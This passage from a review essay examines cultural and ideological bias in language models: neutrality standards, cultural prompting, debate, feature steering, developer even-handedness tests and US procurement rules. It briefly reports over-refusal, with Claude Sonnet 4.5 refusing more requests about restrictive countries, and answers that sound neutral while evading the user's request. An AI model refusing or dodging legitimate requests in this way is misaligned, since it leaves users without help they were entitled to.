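| Accurate | Correct details, but no correct country | Each as strong as the evidence allows |
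| Adapted to the user | The user's own country, if known | A better essay for the user's own side |

Buyl and colleagues regard neutrality as culturally and ideologically defined, so they map how models differ from one another instead of choosing a neutral standard and measuring each model's distance from it. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it can't reveal a lean that all of them share.

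Fisher and colleagues agree that full political neutrality is impossible, because a midpoint between left and right is itself a position and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. They argue that developers can still approximate neutrality, and they describe eight ways to do it. A model can refuse a question, answer a safer related one, present every reasonable view, label its answer as slanted, treat all users alike, or mirror each user's views. Developers can also publish a model's biases, and society can rely on a variety of models with different slants.

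They rate these methods on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. Treating all users alike fails only on control. Mirroring users' views gives them control but fails on fairness and safety, since it may reinforce what they already believe.

Treating opposing views equally conflicts with accuracy when the evidence favours one side. Fisher and colleagues warn that giving them equal space can make a poorly supported view look credible. Vought's memorandum calls for both truthfulness and ideological neutrality but does not rank them. In *AI free from bias and ideology is a fantasy*, Humphreys sees a contradiction in demanding unbiased AI while dictating how models discuss diversity, equity and inclusion.

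The definition of neutrality can also favour one of the sources being compared. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had models rate articles from Wikipedia and its AI-written rival, Grokipedia, for neutrality. It based its definition on Wikipedia's own policy because Grokipedia offered no alternative. The study then repeated some ratings without the definition to check whether the definition had given Wikipedia an advantage.

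Presenting every reasonable view seems to avoid many of these conflicts, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. The approach is close to what research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make models serve people who disagree, calls Overton pluralism. When Fisher and colleagues tested models on questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted direct answers rather than a range of views. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of the questions directly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints on 68.8% and avoided another 16.7%. Claude's more even-handed answers were worse by the researchers' standard, though a government that rejects some of those rights would probably consider them better.

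Dhingra distinguishes two kinds of pluralism: variety across repeated answers and several views within one answer. Variety across answers works well for weddings, where one user might read about Lagos and another about Lima. On the tax, a model could match public opinion exactly by arguing in favour to 60% of users and against to 40%, but every user would still receive a partisan essay. A political question therefore usually needs several views in the same answer.

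The choice is hardest for questions that are both cultural and political. Suppose a person in Nigeria and a person in Sweden each ask whether abortion is justifiable. An answer adapted to each country would mostly repeat what most people there think and could hide the views of those who disagree. Giving both people the same answer would treat them equally but might present arguments from one country's debate as universal. A model could set out the main arguments and then describe how opinion divides where the user lives, though its developer would still have to choose which arguments to include.

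## What has been tried to reduce each kind of bias

A remedy for cultural bias can make ideological bias worse, and vice versa. Most remedies for cultural bias adapt a model's answers to the person asking, so that a user in Lagos who asks for a description of a wedding gets a Nigerian one, while most remedies for ideological bias make the answers depend less on who is asking, so that a socialist and a libertarian get equally good essays about the same tax.

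### Naming the country

Cultural prompting means telling the model to answer as, or for, a person from a named country. It is the easiest remedy to apply, since it takes one extra sentence and no training. In the study by Tao and colleagues, it moved the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o closer to a country's position on the cultural map for 71% to 81% of countries. For some of the others, such as Finland, there was little room for improvement because GPT-4o's answers were already close to the country's position.

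Luther and Brown tried the method on their eight models, most of them newer. They repeated Hofstede's survey with each of their six countries named in the prompt, then added up the differences between a model's six scores and the country's. The table shows how naming a country changed this distance, summed over all eight models:

| Country named in the prompt | Change in distance from that country |
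|---|---|
| India | −22.3% |
| Japan | −19.1% |
| China | −17.2% |
| United States | −13.2% |
| Iran | +3.5% |
| France | +13.6% |

Seven of the eight models moved closer to the named countries overall. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance fell by 24%, from 1,037 points to 792. Llama 3.1 moved away from five of the six countries. GPT-4, the oldest of the eight, ended up closest at 668 points, so newer models were not clearly better at adapting.

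When the prompt named France, all eight models scored closer to the United States than to France, by 72 points on average, or 12 points per score. Luther and Brown take this as a sign that American culture dominates how the models represent the West. But these distances depend on the same uncertain constants as the study's rankings, and other constants could turn some of the gains into losses, or losses into gains.

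A model's answers can move closer to those of people in a country without matching them, as Khan and colleagues found when they compared such answers with those of real people.

### Asking in the user's language

Prompting a model in the local language takes no extra effort for someone who speaks it, but Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found it less effective than naming the country. Luther and Brown add that this method relies on the user, whereas a developer can name a country in the system prompt.

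Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, tested whether asking in Chinese reduces Western bias. They wrote 100 questions in English and Chinese about food, festivals, manners, daily habits and traditions. Other models labelled each answer as leaning towards a region or having no cultural bias. In Chinese, 38% to 48% of the answers leaned East Asian, depending on the prompting method, and 8% to 14% still leaned Western.

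Tan and colleagues conclude that switching to Chinese only moves the bias. That is true if the answer should be general, but someone who asks in Chinese what to cook for a festival may well want a Chinese dish and would find a survey of world cuisine less useful.

### A debate between cultural roles

Tan and colleagues' own remedy is to have five copies of a model debate each question. Each copy plays a different person: a Dutch urban planner, a Chinese student, a Kenyan health worker, a Jordanian caterer or an Indian engineer. The copies first answer separately, then each reads the other four answers and revises its own, looking for common ground. A final call to the model merges the revised answers, so each question takes 11 calls instead of one.

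They measured the share of answers with no cultural bias in two ways. One was the average verdict of eight models acting as judges, and the other was a vote among judges playing cultural roles. Each cell gives the share for ordinary answers and then for the debate:

| Model and language | Average of eight judges | Vote among cultural roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 47.6% → 57.6% | 69% → 86% |
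| Mistral Large, English | 43.9% → 58.0% | 62% → 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 53.0% → 62.0% | 81% → 94% |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 52.8% → 59.4% | 77% → 83% |
| Mistral Large, Chinese | 45.9% → 52.2% | 60% → 69% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 59.4% → 63.5% | 73% → 75% |

The debate also raised the share from 86.5% to 96.8% on 378 Arabic questions from CAMeL, with GPT-5 as the judge.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size, because the judges disagreed widely. The share of GPT-4o's English debate answers rated as having no bias was 99% with one judge and only 11% with another. With a third judge, DeepSeek-R1, the share fell from 30% before the debate to 21% after it. The vote shows larger gains in English, but it counts ties as "no bias", and its judges play the same kind of roles as the debaters.

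The roles seemed to help. In one test, the full method scored 80%, compared with 59% without the roles and 61% without the instruction to seek common ground. A third round of debate lowered the score to 64%, which Tan and colleagues attributed to lost cultural detail. They ran each test only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

In the second round, the copies have to turn culture-specific details into general principles, so a vague answer can score well. Variety also depends on which roles take part. In one example, the debate added mansaf, Jordan's national dish, and ugali, a Kenyan staple, to an answer about food. Two of the roles come from those countries, and none comes from the Americas.

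### Steering a model's internal features

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, changed a model's internal state rather than its prompt. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break down the numbers inside a model into thousands of features. Many features respond to one recognisable subject, such as tea or olive oil.

They collected 4,334 statements about 22 countries, about half of them written by GPT-4.1, and found the features that best revealed which country a statement was about. For each country, they calculated the average activity of these features and subtracted the average for the other countries. They then converted the difference into a direction, v, and added it to the model's internal state, h, while it wrote:

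new h = h + α × v

A larger α pushes the model harder towards the country. The researchers tested this on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, mostly with creative writing. The same features also showed which country an answer most resembled. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Condition | Closest to the United States | Closest to the United Kingdom | Concentration (0 is an even split) |
|---|---|---|---|
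| No country named | 33.1% | 26.9% | 0.333 |
| Prompt includes "I am from" a country | 19.8% | 15.5% | 0.115 |
| Most balanced form of steering | 13.1% | 10.7% | 0.045 |

An even split would give each of the 22 countries about 4.5%. Steering amplifies the same features that the researchers used to measure improvement, so some of the improvement results from how they measured it.

Comparisons by two other models are better evidence. Steered answers beat answers to a prompt naming the country on faithfulness to the culture in 48% of comparisons and lost in 24%. On mentioning rarer cultural details, they won 53% and lost 17%. Naming the country and steering together worked better still, winning 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity. However, the researchers chose each country's α by looking for the smallest value that beat the prompt, which probably favours steering in these comparisons.

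The gains varied by country. Steering alone won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand and lost 3, but for Egypt it won only 5 and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost 5. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the model needed the name to identify the culture before steering could strengthen it, though they don't know why.

Steering requires access to a model's internal numbers, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot don't have. It also requires a lot of written material about a country. The researchers kept only countries with at least 500 statements in their source, and none of the 22 is in South America or sub-Saharan Africa. So the method is least available for some of the places that models describe worst.

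### Tuning, regional models and raters from many countries

Developers can also retrain the model. In *CultureLLM* (2024), Li, Chen and colleagues took 50 questions from the World Values Survey, generated reworded versions of them and tuned GPT-3.5 on the answers of nine cultures. The tuned models scored 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5 on 60 test datasets. Most of these datasets test how well a model detects things like offensive language, so the gain is weak evidence of which country a model assumes by default.

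Training a model on more cultural examples doesn't always help. Sahu and colleagues gave Tiny Aya Global extra tuning on such examples, which barely changed its cultural scores and made it worse at mathematics.

National models go further by including a country's text from the start. Luther and Brown describe the results of attempts in Sweden and Japan as limited. They add that a developer with users in many countries would need many such models, which would be expensive. A small language may not have enough text to train a strong model, and adding English text could bring back the default that the project was meant to avoid. AceGPT's refusals to answer make it unclear whether its extra Arabic training changed its values.

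Developers can also widen the group of people who judge a model's answers. For the PRISM project (2024), Kirk and colleagues collected ratings from 1,500 people from 75 countries in 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Developers could use this data to reduce bias, but they would still have to decide how to combine conflicting ratings. If they average them, a large group's preferences can outweigh a small group's, as happens in web text.

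For the *CARE* project (2025), Guo, Naous and colleagues collected native speakers' ratings of 31,700 answers to 3,490 questions about culture, and tuned several models on them. This improved the models' cultural awareness more than tuning on larger sets of general ratings did. Models that started with more knowledge of a culture gained the most, so the ratings seem to have helped them use that knowledge. As with any preference tuning, adding raters helps only if the answers they compare differ in cultural content.

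### Side effects of adapting to a culture

When Luther and Brown told models to answer for Japan, the models' answers placed less value on free time than real Japanese respondents do and were surprisingly strict about company rules. The answers seem to reflect the stereotype of the overworked, obedient employee. Stronger steering could make this worse, and Khanuja and colleagues warn that too much of it could produce caricatures. They found that steered answers contained rarer details, but this doesn't rule out caricature, since caricatures can contain rare details too.

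These methods also treat a country as if everyone in it agreed. Suppose 60% of a country's people think abortion is never justifiable and 40% think it sometimes is. A model that imitates the most typical person from that country will always answer "never", leaving out the view of the other 40%. The debate has the same problem on a larger scale, with one health worker in Nairobi representing all of Africa.

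Most importantly, developers need a way to identify which culture the model should adapt to. A developer could guess from the user's location, but in a city where 30% of residents grew up abroad, this would assign many of them the wrong country. Guessing from names has similar problems, as the different answers for people called Juan showed. Asking the user is more accurate, though it takes an extra step and some people would rather not say. Even a correct guess can be unhelpful, for example when a user in Delhi is planning a wedding in Italy.

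### Training and testing for even-handedness

The best-documented remedies for ideological bias come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes two. The first is a system prompt that instructs Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. The second, in use since early 2024, is post-training that rewards answers that match written character traits. One of these traits is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

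Anthropic tested six models on 150 topics using 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as requests to argue for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

| Model | Even-handedness score | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
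| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

These scores compare finished models, and Anthropic gives no figures for Claude before the training or without the system prompt. Anthropic says system prompts can make a substantial difference, so GPT-5 might have scored higher with one.

A Claude model graded other Claude models for even-handedness, but GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts 92% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends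 partly on how strictly the grader treats evasive answers.

OpenAI scored answers for bias from 0 to 1, looking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving the model's own opinion, covering only one side and refusing without good reason. Two earlier models, GPT-4o and o3, scored 0.107 and 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal questions drew the most biased answers, more so than charged conservative ones.

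OpenAI doesn't say which change to its training produced the improvement, and it used one of its GPT-5 models as the grader. The company estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but most of those answers aren't about politics. If one answer in 100 is, up to 1% of the political answers could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

Tests in 2026 suggest that good scores on developers' own political bias tests don't carry over to every political task. Anthropic's test mostly covers American politics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more of the Oversight Board's requests about restrictive countries than about freer ones. OpenAI's test leaves out web search, and GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always chose the Democrat when Convovo made it pick a candidate. A similar problem could arise whenever a user asks for a direct recommendation.

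### Balanced tuning data and system instructions

Developers could also balance the political examples they use for fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues labeled about 22,700 of every million Olmo 3 fine-tuning examples as left-leaning and 3,600 as right-leaning. Adding 19,100 right-leaning examples per million would equalize the two counts and enlarge the dataset by less than 2%.

Ceron and colleagues did not retrain the model on balanced data, so it is unknown whether this would work. The base version already leaned left, so balanced tuning might only stop the lean from growing. The two sides could also have equal numbers of examples that differ in quality. If one side's examples were careful essays and the other's were angry comments, the model could learn to argue well only for the first side.

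System instructions are cheaper than retraining a model and take effect at once, but it is hard to make them change only the intended behavior, as xAI's changes to Grok showed. They also apply only in the products where the developer includes them. Companies that build their own products on Claude don't have to follow the standards Anthropic sets for its own app, and can configure the model to reflect their own views.

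### The American order on ideological neutrality

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its results as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". In July 2025, President Trump had signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires factual accuracy and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas".

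Vought's December 2025 guidance turned these principles into contract terms. Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was made and tested, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask about training, filters and changes made to comply with foreign laws. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless the government extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its purchasing staff in May.

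The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, revised its proposed standard clause for AI contracts. The first draft, in March 2026, listed diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft dropped that example but kept the principles. It also required the government to give a seller written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending the contract and charging the seller for removing the model.

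A coalition including the privacy group EPIC called the neutrality provision technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, August 2026) reported that technology companies also objected.

The final clause took effect on 19 October, and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) says formal rulemaking will follow. Most of the language about neutrality has gone, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Sellers must now make "reasonable efforts" to design models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government can test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend their use at any time.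 Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

The final wording is softer but in one way more practical, because the clause allows the government to test what a model writes. The order's neutrality rule partly concerns what developers intended, which outsiders can rarely establish. The government also decides what counts as bias, so EPIC's concern about political misuse still applies. The order's two principles remain in effect. Vought's guidance is still in force, and on 23 October the Pentagon issued its own purchasing guidance to support the principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

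Neither Vought's guidance nor the GSA clause, as Will describes it, sets a score that a model has to reach, so it is hard to tell whether the order has made any model more neutral. GPT-5's lower scores don't show that it has, because GPT-5 came out only two weeks after the order and OpenAI had already been working on the problem for months.

### How a remedy for one bias affects the other

The evidence for the two sets of remedies has different weaknesses. Researchers have compared answers with and without cultural prompting, debate and steering, so they can attribute a change to the remedy. But they tested narrow tasks and often relied on unreliable judges. The companies tested more realistic political requests but published only scores for finished models, which don't show how much any one remedy helped. Few of these tests measured both kinds of bias, so most of what follows is inference.

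Adapting a model to a culture can increase its ideological bias, especially where a government controls the press. Waight and colleagues found that models describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. A user who switches to Chinese to get better advice about a festival may therefore also get a more flattering account of the Communist Party. Regional models carry the same risk, since training Llama 2 on even general Chinese web pages made it describe the government more favourably.

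Naming a country brings in its people's moral and political views along with its customs. A model told to answer as a Jordanian will probably become more conservative about abortion. That is accurate for a user who wants to know what Jordanians think, but it pushes a Jordanian who wants help making up her own mind towards the majority view. Feature steering could mix culture and politics less obviously. One of the Russia-specific features that Khanuja and colleagues found concerns sanctions and geopolitics, so steering a story towards Russian culture might also bring the war into it.

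Debate and more diverse raters might help reduce both cultural and ideological bias. Raters from more religious or conservative countries could offset the left-wing preference that Fulay and colleagues found in reward models, although they could also introduce a different political bias in its place. Debate could bring up political arguments that a single answer would leave out. But Tan and colleagues designed their version to find common ground, which is the wrong goal when the user wants to understand a disagreement.

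Even-handedness training does little to reduce cultural bias. A model can treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still assume that everyone votes in American elections, and training it on mostly American disputes might strengthen that assumption. One of Anthropic's character traits for Claude, respect for traditional values and institutions alongside progressive views, is more relevant to cultural bias. It might reduce the lean towards self-expression on the cultural map, but Anthropic has not published a test of this.

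The American order does little about cultural defaults either. Federal agencies usually want American law, units and customs, so a model that assumes them will suit their needs.

### What the results suggest about causes

Prompting and steering change a model's answers without new training text, so when they work, the model must already have learned something about the culture that its answers didn't reflect. Before steering, Gemma's answers for Thailand, India and South Korea scored below 2 out of 10 for cultural faithfulness, yet steering improved most of them. Luther and Brown conclude from their results that models reflect the biases of their training data. That may be true, but the success of a one-sentence prompt is equally consistent with the model having learned its default in post-training.

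Failures are harder to interpret because the model may still have the relevant knowledge. Steering alone did badly for Egypt but worked when the prompt also named the country, so the model did have relevant knowledge. More cultural tuning did not improve Tiny Aya's answers about northern Nigeria. Missing knowledge is the more likely cause there, and the remedy would be more training text about the region.

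The cause of ideological bias is even harder to infer from a successful remedy. Post-training or a system prompt could hide a bias that came from the pretraining text, a possibility that Tam's study of Llama 3.1 supports. The hidden bias could return in any task that the training didn't cover.
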